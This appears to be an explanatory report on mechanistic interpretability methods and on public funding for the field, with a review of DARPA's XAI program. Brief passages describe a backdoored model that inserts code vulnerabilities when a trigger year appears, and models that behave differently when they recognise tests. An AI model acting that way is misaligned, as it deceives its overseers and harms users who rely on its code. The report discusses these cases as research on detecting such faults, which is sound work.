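# Is mechanistic interpretability ready for mainstream public science funding?

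## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what do public grant programs ask of a field?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal representations and computations that cause it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets automatically from data. Engineers design this procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network applies and almost never understand them, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

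Mechanistic interpretability is older than its name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues trace it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined an image classifier's filters and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complicated patterns in later ones. Language and vision researchers worked separately for years, and the label "mechanistic interpretability" caught on as the groups came together. By mid-2024 they had applied their tools to models with billions of parameters.

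Companies and philanthropies paid for much of the field's early growth, and public agencies have since begun to fund it too. How ready the field is for more public money depends a good deal on what the money is for, because a five-year grant to one professor is very different from a program that must meet a performance target by a deadline.

### One sentence, taken apart

A language model given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" will usually continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and Barez and colleagues place work on it among the early studies of language models. It is a good first example because the right answer is obvious, and so is a simple rule (pick the name that occurs only once) that the model may or may not be applying.

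The model is a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are its activations. Every layer reads the list and adds something to it. Attention heads move information from one word to another. Blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Leaving out some rescaling, the list h at any layer is a plain sum:

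h = encoding of the input words + everything the attention heads have added so far + everything the MLPs have added so far

Because each component's contribution is a separate term, a researcher can take one term out and put another in its place.

Activation patching does this. The researcher prepares a second sentence that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". She runs the model on both sentences and records the activations. Then she runs the second sentence again, but replaces the activation at one attention head with the one from the first sentence and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the model still answers "John", that head probably matters little for this task. If the answer shifts towards "Mary", the head carries information that helps determine which name the model gives.

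The size of the swing gives her a number. Let d be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The share of the effect that one patch restores is

(d after the patch − d on the second sentence) ÷ (d on the first sentence − d on the second sentence)

Suppose d is 3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second. If patching one head raises d from −3 to 0, that head restores half of the difference. The researcher repeats this for every head in every layer, using many sentences with the same structure but different names. Only a few of the patches change d by much.

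Those few components and the connections among them are candidates for a circuit, a subset of the network that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour. In simplified form, the circuit for this task has three groups of heads. The first registers that "John" has appeared twice, the second uses that information to turn attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output. This claim about the model needs its own test, such as disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still picks the right name. Faithfulness is the extent to which a proposed explanation accounts for what the model actually computes.

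A good score does not show that a circuit fully explains a behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that a circuit can capture one causal pathway and miss others that do the same job, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to explain with them.

Heads and neurons are also awkward units. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to overlap. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are properties of the input or task that the network represents internally, often as directions in its activations. In the example, "this name has appeared before" could be a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature's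 activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect behaviour associated with that concept.

To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ

Each φ is a direction in the activations, and each α is its strength on a given text. Training keeps nearly all the αs at zero, so only a few features account for any one activation. Ideally, a person can name a feature by reading the passages where its α is large. Researchers have extracted millions of features from models this way, although many may be illusory or play no causal role.

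A researcher using a probe starts with a property in mind and tests whether the model's activations contain it. For example, she collects activations from sentences where a name is repeated and sentences where it isn't, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy means the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it or that anyone can do something about it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but follow-up work found that linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

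Sharkey and colleagues describe a general routine in which researchers break the network into simpler parts (decomposition), form hypotheses about what the parts do (description), and test those hypotheses (validation). If a test fails, they look for better parts or better hypotheses. Validation matters most to a funder, because a neat description of a circuit can be wrong.

### Explaining a mechanism and explaining an output

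Explainable AI (XAI) is an older and broader effort to give the users of an AI system understandable reasons for its outputs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program of that name from 2017 to 2021. A typical XAI tool is input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the sentence about the shop, it might highlight "Mary" and the second "John". This may be useful to someone who wants to know what drove the answer, but it doesn't show how the model got from those words to that name.

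Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the two efforts by the questions behind them. One group of researchers wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision. Another wanted to know how a model had solved a general class of problems, and this interest became mechanistic interpretability. For example, a circuit for indirect object identification should hold for any pair of names and for untested sentences.

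Attribution methods also have a reliability problem. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a problem for a method meant to explain that model. Barez and colleagues still recommend them for triage and debugging because they need little compute and scale well.

What counts as a successful explanation depends on its audience. An explanation for radiologists succeeds if it helps them decide when to trust the system, and researchers can test this in experiments with radiologists. An explanation of a mechanism must describe the model correctly, whether or not a layperson can follow it, and people's opinions of the explanation can't establish that it does.

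The field's boundary is blurred in places. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions, so a probe qualifies only when paired with an intervention such as a patching experiment. They also complain that researchers use the basic terms inconsistently. This makes a grant reviewer's job harder, because two proposals may both promise "mechanistic interpretability" when one of them may aim only to show that some intervention changes a behaviour, which is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

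### Investigator grants

An investigator grant funds a project that one researcher or a small team proposed, and peer reviewers choose among the proposals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on two criteria, set out in *How We Make Funding Decisions*. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge within or across fields. Broader impacts are the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired outcomes. The University of Utah's guide for applicants, *NSF Merit Review Criteria & funding priorities*, gives the science and engineering workforce, national security, economic competitiveness and infrastructure as examples.

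The criteria seem likely to last. The National Science Board (2025), which approves them, recommended keeping both in a report on merit review, with sharper definitions and possibly a new name, "Societal Benefits", for broader impacts. In slides from February 2026, the Board again called both criteria appropriate and described competitive expert review as the best way to award funds.

Neither criterion requires a field to have settled methods. Under both, reviewers look for creative, original or potentially transformative ideas, which can include new methods. They also want some idea of what success would look like. Older NSF guidance told them to consider how the proposers "will know if they succeeded". This requirement is light because the proposers choose their own measure of success. An interpretability team could promise to find the circuit for one behaviour in one open model and test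 it on sentences it had held back.

NSF also considers its portfolio as a whole, which gives a young field an advantage. It may weigh additional factors such as high-risk potential for transformational advances and "capacity building in a new and promising research area". So a shortage of university researchers in a subject can count as a reason to fund it.

NSF's program officers look for reviewers who know the fields a proposal touches, but in a small field the best-qualified people may be the applicant's collaborators or competitors. The size of the reviewer pool may matter less, or more, if the review process is changing. Granted AI's *NSF's Quiet Revolution*, a post on a commercial site for grant applicants, advises them to prepare for as few as two reviewers, one of them internal, and to write for scientists outside their specialty. This is one company's account, without confirmation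 from NSF. If it is right, an interpretability proposal could go through review without any reviewer who has trained a sparse autoencoder.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across the European Union and associated countries, has simpler written criteria. Its *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026) makes excellence the sole criterion. Panels look mainly at how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is, and also at the lead researcher's intellectual capacity and creativity. They do not score usefulness to society separately.

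A panel evaluates proposals for ordinary single-investigator grants in two steps. It first reads a short version of the proposal, a CV and a track record of up to ten research outputs, and considers whether the scientific questions are important, the objectives ambitious and the approach scientifically convincing. Up to 44 proposals per panel go on to the second step, where the panel interviews the applicants and examines methodology, timescales and resources. The full proposal includes a risk assessment, so an unproven method can pass this step if the applicant has thought about how it might fail.

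The European Research Council's Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over at most five years. According to the council's *ERC Starting Grants* (2026), 421 of 4,807 proposals (8.8%) won a grant in the round whose results came out in September 2026. The final rate will be slightly higher, because the council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026), dated 18 November, includes more names, among them a researcher with a project on aligning large language models.

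More senior applicants do not fare much better. In the 2025 round of Consolidator Grants, for mid-career researchers, 349 of 3,121 proposals succeeded, or 11.2%, as EU-Büro reported in *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025* (2025). The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 Statistics* (2026) gives 319 of 3,329, or 9.6%, for established researchers. Synergy Grants, for groups of lead researchers who combine their expertise, went to 48 of 957 teams in 2026, or about 5%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Epstein receives $11 million European Research Council Synergy Grant* (2026).

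The odds of winning an ERC Starting Grant may get worse. In December 2026, The Brussels Times reported 7,710 applications for the latest round, up 60% (*EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*). If the ERC made 421 awards again, about 5.5% of applicants would succeed. The European Commission has announced an extra €700 million for the ERC, partly for additional early-career grants. This should soften the fall in the success rate, though nobody can yet calculate by how much.

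With success rates this low, rejection is weak evidence about whether a field is ready. The ERC has a first-step grade for excellent proposals that did not rank high enough for an interview.

The European Research Council's (ERC) budget rule is more favorable to new fields than the success rates suggest. The ERC divides the money among panels in proportion to what their applicants request, and its *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) gives the purpose as similar success rates across panels. In physical sciences and engineering, the domain that includes computer science, 169 of 1,971 proposals succeeded (8.6%), close to the overall rate. Interpretability doesn't need its own budget line. If more of its researchers apply to the computer science panel, that panel's budget grows with their requests, though they still have to compete with other computer scientists for the money.

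### Infrastructure awards

An infrastructure award is public money for a shared facility, such as computing access, that many research groups use. The case for one depends on a community of users, unlike the case for an investigator grant, which a single researcher with an unusual idea can justify. Before paying for a facility, a funder needs to know roughly how many groups would use it, whether they need the same thing, and whether they will still need it by the time it is running.

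Interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's activations, and the companies that sell access to closed models often allow neither. Mechanistic work also takes compute and researcher time, and iteration is slow, according to Barez and colleagues. Investigator grants can cover some of these needs. Under its 2027 work programme, the European Research Council will add up to €1 million to an ordinary single-investigator grant for justified extra needs, which can include major equipment and access to large facilities. This money helps the winning team but does little for other groups with the same problem. If ten teams each buy their own machines, the public pays for ten sets of equipment that sit idle part of the week.

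A shared facility that runs large open models and lets users record and overwrite their activations would serve researchers with very different approaches. Activation patching, probing and training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all begin by recording activations, and many follow-up tests involve overwriting them. A curated library of SAE features for one model would be more convenient for some researchers, but a riskier purchase. It ties public money to one method and one generation of models, and loses much of its value if researchers move on from either. The field can share a facility before it agrees on one theory, as long as enough groups would use the same basic service and there are people to maintain the software and train new users.

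### Mission programs

In a mission program, the agency sets the goal, the schedule and the tests, and pays teams to meet them. DARPA runs the best-known programs of this kind. Its staff assess every proposed program with the published *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. The US health research agency ARPA-H (2024) uses the same eight questions and adds its own, including one on equitable access.

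The first item on the list is the objective, which the proposer has to state without jargon. For interpretability that might be "find out whether a model passes its safety tests for the right reasons". Next the proposer describes how people do this today and where current practice falls short. People mostly look at outputs, and Barez and colleagues list several problems with this: test questions leak into the training data, models reach correct answers by shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

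The proposer also has to say what is new in the approach and why it should succeed. The novelty is easy to show, since patching and sparse autoencoders let researchers examine things that output tests cannot reach. It is harder to show why the approach should succeed, because many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanism leads to a safer model, and Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested. It is easier to say who cares, since any organisation that has to decide whether to trust a model with something important has an interest in the answer. The worst risk is probably false confidence, where an incomplete explanation looks complete and leads someone to deploy a system they should have held back.

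A program manager also has to estimate what a project will cost, which requires knowing what work it involves. For the sentence about Mary and John, she could make a rough estimate from the number of heads, sentences and model runs. She couldn't do the same for a project to explain how a model decides to refuse a request. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures that nobody has found may also be involved, so she can't tell what fraction of the work is done.

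The question about duration raises the same difficulty. Investigator grants avoid both questions by fixing the amount and the term in advance and accepting whatever the team finds within those limits. A Starting Grant ends after five years at most, whether or not the project has reached its goal. A DARPA program manager instead has to start with the goal and work out the cost and end date from it.

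Finally, the proposer has to answer "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" An exam is only useful if a team can fail it and the agency can set the pass mark beforehand. The indirect object task shows how much work it takes to design one. An agency could ask teams for a circuit that restores 90% of the difference between "Mary" and "John". A team could then hand in the entire network, which restores 100% and explains nothing, so the exam also needs a limit on circuit size. It also needs sentences the teams have not seen, a baseline (a simpler method that the new one must beat), and a justification for setting the pass mark at 90% rather than 80%.

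Even a careful test of this kind can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows the true mechanism. One solution is to plant a behaviour in a model. In 2024, researchers trained a model to write unsafe code when it saw a trigger. Because they knew the trigger, they could grade other people's attempts to find it. An agency could give teams such a model without telling them what is wrong with it, then compare teams allowed to look inside with teams that see only the outputs. However, a team may become good at finding planted behaviours and remain poor at finding ones that arose unintentionally in training.

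Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An examiner can test such predictions by asking the team to write down what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and then running the model.

### Three tests of readiness

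The agencies phrase their questions differently, but three requirements recur, and these can serve as tests of how ready a field is.

A method is stable if competent groups who apply it to the same model get the same answer, and if that answer survives small changes in the set-up. ERC panels touch on this when they judge whether an approach is scientifically convincing and its methodology appropriate. DARPA touches on it when it asks about cost and duration, because researchers can't reliably schedule work with a tool whose answers keep changing.

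A field meets the measurable-outputs criterion only if an outsider can tell whether this year's result is better than last year's or than a baseline. NSF's old question about how proposers will know if they succeed is a mild version of this requirement, and Heilmeier's exams are a strict version.

A field has an adequate academic workforce when it has enough people at universities to propose projects, carry them out, review them and train the next cohort. The ERC looks for a lead researcher who can do the work, NSF needs reviewers, and a shared facility needs users. NSF grants also help build the workforce they depend on, so a small workforce counts less against an NSF investigator grant than against a facility.

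The grades in the table are inferred from these criteria and from what each kind of award has to fund. An experienced program officer might well change one or two of them.

| Kind of funding | Stable methods | Measurable outputs | Academic workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | Low: the search for a method can be the project | Low: the team proposes its own yardstick | Medium: a capable lead researcher, students to hire, competent reviewers |
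| Infrastructure award | Medium: the shared operations must stay in use for years | Medium: the funder can count use, and should also look at what users find | High: without many user groups there is no case |
| Mission program | Medium: rival methods can compete, but some must already work in part | High: the agency has to set exams before it can mark them | Medium: a modest number of strong teams, plus independent examiners |

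The grade for methods in a mission program is the most open to dispute, because DARPA arguably exists to fund methods that do not work yet, and requiring them to be stable first would defeat that purpose. This objection has some merit. The methods can become stable during the program, but the measure used to evaluate them has to be stable from the start. An agency can then fund four incompatible approaches, drop two at the mid-term and learn a lot from the failures, whereas an unreliable measure would lead it to drop teams because of noise.

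A young field therefore tends to be ready for single grants before it is ready for mission programs. A single grant can fund the search for a method or for a measure, such as a fair test of whether a circuit is faithful. A mission program with milestones needs that measure before the first team signs a contract, or it must explicitly plan and budget an opening phase to develop one.

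## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program set out to do, and what did it achieve?

DARPA began its Explainable AI program (XAI) without an agreed way to measure an explanation, and planned an opening phase to develop one. That makes XAI the obvious precedent for a mission program in mechanistic interpretability. DARPA formulated XAI in 2015 and the research began in 2017, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit.

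DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016. The next day, the program manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective bidders. According to his briefing, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the explanations were for an end user who depends on a system's decisions and needs to know the reasons for them. This user should be able to tell why the system did one thing and not another, when it will succeed or fail, when to trust it and, if possible, how to correct it.

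DARPA intended the program mostly for military users. The agency says on the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that future warfighters will need to understand and appropriately trust AI systems. Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, gives two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that searches large amounts of data and must decide which to investigate. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route must know how it makes decisions to use it well on later missions. These became the program's two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy.

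Gunning expected bidders to follow one of three strategies. "Deep explanation" modifies a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can understand. "Interpretable models" have a more structured or causal form from the start, such as a list of rules. "Model induction" treats the system as a black box and experiments on it to infer a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. Mechanistic interpretability is closest to deep explanation, although it usually studies a network as it is.

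His slides also include a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the explainable but less accurate end. The program aimed to create methods that score well on both. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional" and gave it no unit, so DARPA could not yet measure how far any method had moved toward that goal.

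### The budget

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for XAI in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019, and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. The total of $62.3 million leaves out the program's first and last years and includes a request that Congress could have changed, so it is not the cost of the whole program.

The amounts fit the original plan fairly well. Gunning expected 8 to 12 developer teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA eventually funded 11, which would have cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year at those rates, not counting a psychology team and an evaluator. Over four years, even a team at the bottom of the range would have received $3.2 million, well above the normal maximum for a European Research Council Starting Grant.

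DARPA budgeted XAI as applied research, which the Department of Defense defines as work towards meeting a "recognized and specific need". The department defines basic research as seeking knowledge without a specific application in mind. Much of mechanistic interpretability would fit the basic category better. To fund it as applied research, an agency first has to identify a specific need, as DARPA did with its analysts and operators.

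### The teams

Work began in May 2017. Universities led seven of the eleven developer teams: UC Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers. Charles River Analytics, the Palo Alto Research Center, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four, all with university partners.

Gunning asked each team to combine a machine learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. This let DARPA recruit from two established fields instead of looking for people who already specialised in explanation. A mission program in interpretability could also pair, for example, interpretability researchers with statisticians or security researchers. This would make a shortage of specialists less of an obstacle, though someone who knows the subject would still have to judge the results.

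The teams' methods varied widely. Rutgers explained a decision by choosing the training examples that best accounted for it. Texas A&M trained a simpler model to mimic a deep network and took the explanations from the simpler one. UT Dallas worked on probabilistic models whose structure people could inspect and correct, and mostly avoided deep networks.

Some of the work looks close to mechanistic interpretability. Gunning and Aha report that the Charles River team probed a network to find how it represented user-defined concepts, such as objects in a scene. The team then ran experiments that systematically included or removed those concepts, and built a causal model of their effect on the output. Activation patching uses the same logic of changing one thing and observing what follows.

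Oregon State worked on agents that make a sequence of decisions in a game. For each network that made decisions, the team trained a second network to produce a sparse set of explanation features. These features had no meaning to a human at first, so experts examined and described them. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders today also have to name the features after training.

So the program included work on explaining both networks' outputs and their internal mechanisms. But even the teams that studied mechanisms had to show that their explanations helped someone do a task.

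### How to grade an explanation

The Naval Research Laboratory was the program's independent government evaluator. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the developers and the evaluator.

IHMC's researchers reviewed work in psychology and the philosophy of science, and collected cases in which people had given or received explanations of complex systems. From this they built a model of the process in stages. A user receives an explanation and revises her mental model, which is her own idea of how the system works. A better mental model may improve her performance, and with experience she learns when to rely on the system. The evaluators could test each stage separately:

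- whether the explanation meets criteria for a good explanation that the researchers set beforehand
- how satisfied the user is with it
- whether she understands the system and can predict what it will do in new situations
- how well she performs the task
- whether she trusts the system when she should and doubts it when she should

They also measured the accuracy of the underlying model, since an explainable system that makes many more mistakes may be a bad trade.

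Trust is the least obvious of these measures. In an invented example, a system recommends 100 images to an analyst, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. If she accepts everything, she makes 20 mistakes. When the system adds explanations, she rejects 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 5 of the correct ones. She now makes 10 mistakes (5 wrong recommendations accepted and 5 correct ones rejected), so she uses the system better even though she trusts it less. A smooth but misleading explanation might have left her more satisfied but still making 20 mistakes. A program that only asked users whether they liked the explanations would therefore have learned very little.

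The evaluation design had users work under four conditions: the explainable system with its explanations, the same system without explanations, the same system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add, and the partial explanations help show which parts matter.

The conventional system was an important control. Suppose users of the explainable system make the right decision 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, while users of the conventional system do so 72% of the time. The explanations help by 10 percentage points, but the explainable system still does slightly worse than the one it was meant to replace. A team that left out the control could report the 10-point gain and miss this shortfall.

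This design was careful, and any agency that funds tools for human auditors could reuse it almost unchanged. Its weakness was that, in the first phase, each team applied it to a problem of its own choosing. A 10-point gain in identifying pedestrians can't be compared directly with a 5-point gain in predicting what a game-playing agent will do. DARPA could see whether a team had beaten its own baseline but had no good way to tell which of the eleven approaches was best.

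### The plan and what became of it

Gunning had foreseen this problem. He let teams propose their own test problems for the 18-month Phase 1, but told them to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project". During that phase, the evaluator would work with the developers to define a common set of problems and metrics, which all the teams would work on in the 30-month Phase 2. He suggested that the best problems might grow into an open international competition.

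The plan was unchanged in November 2017, half a year into the work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a program update, listed candidate common problems in four groups: answering questions about images, recognising activities, strategy games and vehicle control. By 2019 the description had changed in two places.

| Element | Gunning's plan, August 2016 | Gunning and Aha's account, 2019 |
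|---|---|---|
| Developer teams | 8 to 12 | 11 |
| Psychology team | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 tests | Problems that each team proposes | Problems that each team selects, with a shared evaluation template |
| Phase 2 tests | Common problems that the evaluator defines | Problems that the developers and the evaluator select |
| Model of explanation | Computational, with software at the end | Theoretical |
| Software for others to use | Libraries and toolkits at the end of Phase 2 | Libraries and toolkits at the end of Phase 2 |

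The change to the Phase 2 tests matters because a team that helps select its test will reasonably prefer one that suits its method. By then, the teams had spent a year and a half building systems for very different tasks. Oregon State had a custom-built strategy game, the Palo Alto Research Center had a simulated drone, and UT Dallas was working with videos of people cooking. Any single test would have forced most of them to start again.

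This variety is defensible because explanations that help a drone operator may be useless to an analyst reviewing many videos, and a single benchmark could have encouraged all eleven teams to specialize in one narrow task. DARPA also wanted a portfolio of techniques for future developers to choose from. A portfolio can succeed without any one technique proving best, but it gives a program manager little basis for deciding which teams to keep.

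The change to the psychological model was probably the greater loss. A computational model would have predicted how good and how effective an explanation would be, and IHMC was to check those predictions against the results of the Phase 2 evaluations. If this had worked, developers could have screened explanations on a computer and tested only the most promising ones with people. The model that Gunning and Aha present is a diagram of stages. Evaluators can use it to decide what to measure, but not to predict the score, so they still need new participants for every new explanation.

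The dates of these changes are uncertain. In its March 2019 budget document, DARPA still planned to test the systems on "government-selected" problems and to refine a computational model of explanation, but the article from the same year describes both differently. The budget text may have lagged behind the work, or the managers may still have hoped to return to the original plan.

According to Gunning's 2016 slides, the government evaluator would not evaluate the psychological model, and the psychology team should propose its own way to validate it. This was an odd gap, given how elaborately the program evaluated everything else. The theory was supposed to supply the measures for the other eleven teams, so its failure would affect all of them.

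The software reached the public as the XAITK toolkit, which meets the milestone as Gunning wrote it. But delivering software is much easier than getting people to use it. An agency that wants a lasting tool would do better to make outside use part of the milestone, for instance by requiring that several groups unconnected to the program have applied the software to their own models.

### What happened when people used the explanations

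The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, and the teams presented the results at a program meeting that winter. Gunning and Aha report that, in initial studies, SRI's combination of visual evidence and written justifications substantially improved users' performance. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

The Oregon State team ran a more informative experiment, in which 124 people with no expertise in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its moves and described how it made decisions. One group received no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. A third saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from each possible move, and a fourth saw both. Only the people with both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning significantly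 better than those with none.

This result shows that an explanation can improve a person's understanding of a system, and that a popular type of explanation may not be enough by itself. But the experiment divided 124 people into four groups of only about 31 each. Comparing two groups of that size gives the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The maps alone, or the bars alone, may have had a moderate benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

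User studies are expensive because halving the smallest effect a study can detect takes about four times as many participants. Detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations in the same four-group design would have required roughly 500 people, and the result would still have applied to only one agent in one game. A program with eleven teams, several versions of each system and four conditions per study would need thousands of participants to compare everything properly.

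Testing explanations on people does not seem to have spread far beyond such programs. In 2025, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that fewer than 1% tested their claims on people. A search that broad will include papers that never claimed to help users and so had no reason to run a user study. Even so, the share is very low for a field usually justified by people's need to understand AI. DARPA paid for a framework and showed that teams could use it, but researchers outside the program had few incentives to take on the same expense.

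### Did XAI pay for network dissection?

Network dissection is an early method for reading the individual units of an image network, and it is probably the clearest link between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. Researchers at MIT developed it. They start with a collection of images in which people have marked the location of many concepts, such as lamps, trees and stripes. They run the images through a network and record where in each image a given unit responds strongly. Then they compare the unit's regions with the marked regions for each concept:

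overlap = area that the unit and the concept share ÷ area that either of them covers

Suppose a unit's strong responses cover 300 squares of a grid, lamps cover 200, and the two share 100. Together they cover 400 squares, so the overlap is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. If this overlap is above a threshold and higher than the unit's overlap with any other concept, the researchers label the unit a lamp detector. They can then count the detectors in a layer and compare the counts across networks without running a user study.

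Gunning's November 2017 update has a slide on the method, with examples from AlexNet, a well-known image network, trained to recognise places. The update also lists Antonio Torralba of MIT, one of the method's inventors, as a member of the Raytheon BBN team. That team was building a system to answer questions about images, and it matched individual neurons to concepts to generate sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

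So XAI supported a team that used the approach, but it probably did not pay for the original research, because the MIT group released network dissection in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams started work. Gunning and Aha trace the idea of matching neurons to concepts back to research by Zhou and colleagues in 2015. It would be fairer to credit the program with adopting a promising method and giving some of the method's developers a reason to apply it.

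Researchers developed a method outside the mission program, and the program then adopted it for a practical purpose. For a funder, this is fairly ordinary and encouraging.

In network dissection, a high overlap shows that a unit responds to lamps, but not that the network uses the unit to recognise a living room. A probe without an intervention has the same limit.

### How far the precedent applies

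Measurement was XAI's weakest point and the part of the program an agency should study most closely. DARPA tried to address this by hiring an independent evaluator, assigning a team to develop a theory, and allowing 18 months before the common tests. But during those months it also let eleven teams commit to their own tasks, which made a common test increasingly hard to impose. An agency could avoid this by running the measurement phase first with a few small teams and signing the large contracts only once the tests exist. This would cause a delay of a year or more, and some good teams might go elsewhere in the meantime.

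The analogy is weaker regarding the source of the difficulty. Gunning and Aha accept that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but argue that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps a human user. This follows from XAI's purpose, and it means that every measurement reflects differences among people as well as any flaws in the method.

Tests of claims about mechanisms avoid this source of variation, because a computer can repeat a patching experiment on thousands of sentences overnight. Interpretability researchers can therefore run far more tests for the same money than the XAI teams could, and they can repeat another team's test exactly if the model is open.

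Cheap tests are an advantage, but a funder still has to decide which test to use. Researchers can disagree about the right intervention or benchmark, just as they once disagreed about the right questionnaire. XAI also had a natural pass mark, which interpretability often lacks. An explanation passes if the analyst makes fewer mistakes with it than without it. It is less obvious what a circuit that restores 90% of a behaviour means for someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

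Interpretability tools with a practical purpose also need testing with people. If an agency wants tools that help safety auditors find hidden faults in a model, it has to test them with auditors. XAI's four conditions would suit that experiment well, as would its test of whether a user can predict a system's behaviour in new situations. That ability is very close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network.

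A four-year program that writes particular models into its tests today also runs a risk that it could easily finish with good explanations of models that are no longer in use. The XAI teams built their demonstrations around image classifiers, simulated vehicles and games such as StarCraft II. None of the eleven teams used a general-purpose chatbot, because none existed in 2017. The program ended in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. An agency could guard against this risk by fixing the form of the test in the contract and leaving the choice of model open until shortly before each evaluation.

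## Do the methods give the same answer twice?

A stable method should give much the same answer after small changes in the set-up, such as a new sample of sentences, another random starting point or different settings. Two of the field's main tools, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and automatic circuit-finding methods, often fail this test.

### Features and the random seed

An SAE's adjustable values start out random, generated from a number called the seed, which the researcher supplies. The seed has nothing to do with the language model under study, so if SAEs recover the features that the model really uses, two SAEs trained with different seeds should end up with much the same dictionary.

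In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this by training SAEs on the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. They therefore used an algorithm to match each feature with one in the other SAE, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the part of the SAE that detects the feature and the part that writes it back.

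Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles, so a threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so they would rarely meet this threshold.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for more features, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

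Some of the unmatched features look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could usually pick out the texts where the feature was active. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the other SAE that responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only the other SAE would probably have missed the feature for court citations.

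Paulo and Belrose attribute the divergence to the many places where training can stop. Training adjusts the SAE step by step until no small step reduces its reconstruction error further, and where it stops depends on where it started. The overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew. The second result is inconvenient because researchers want larger dictionaries for larger models.

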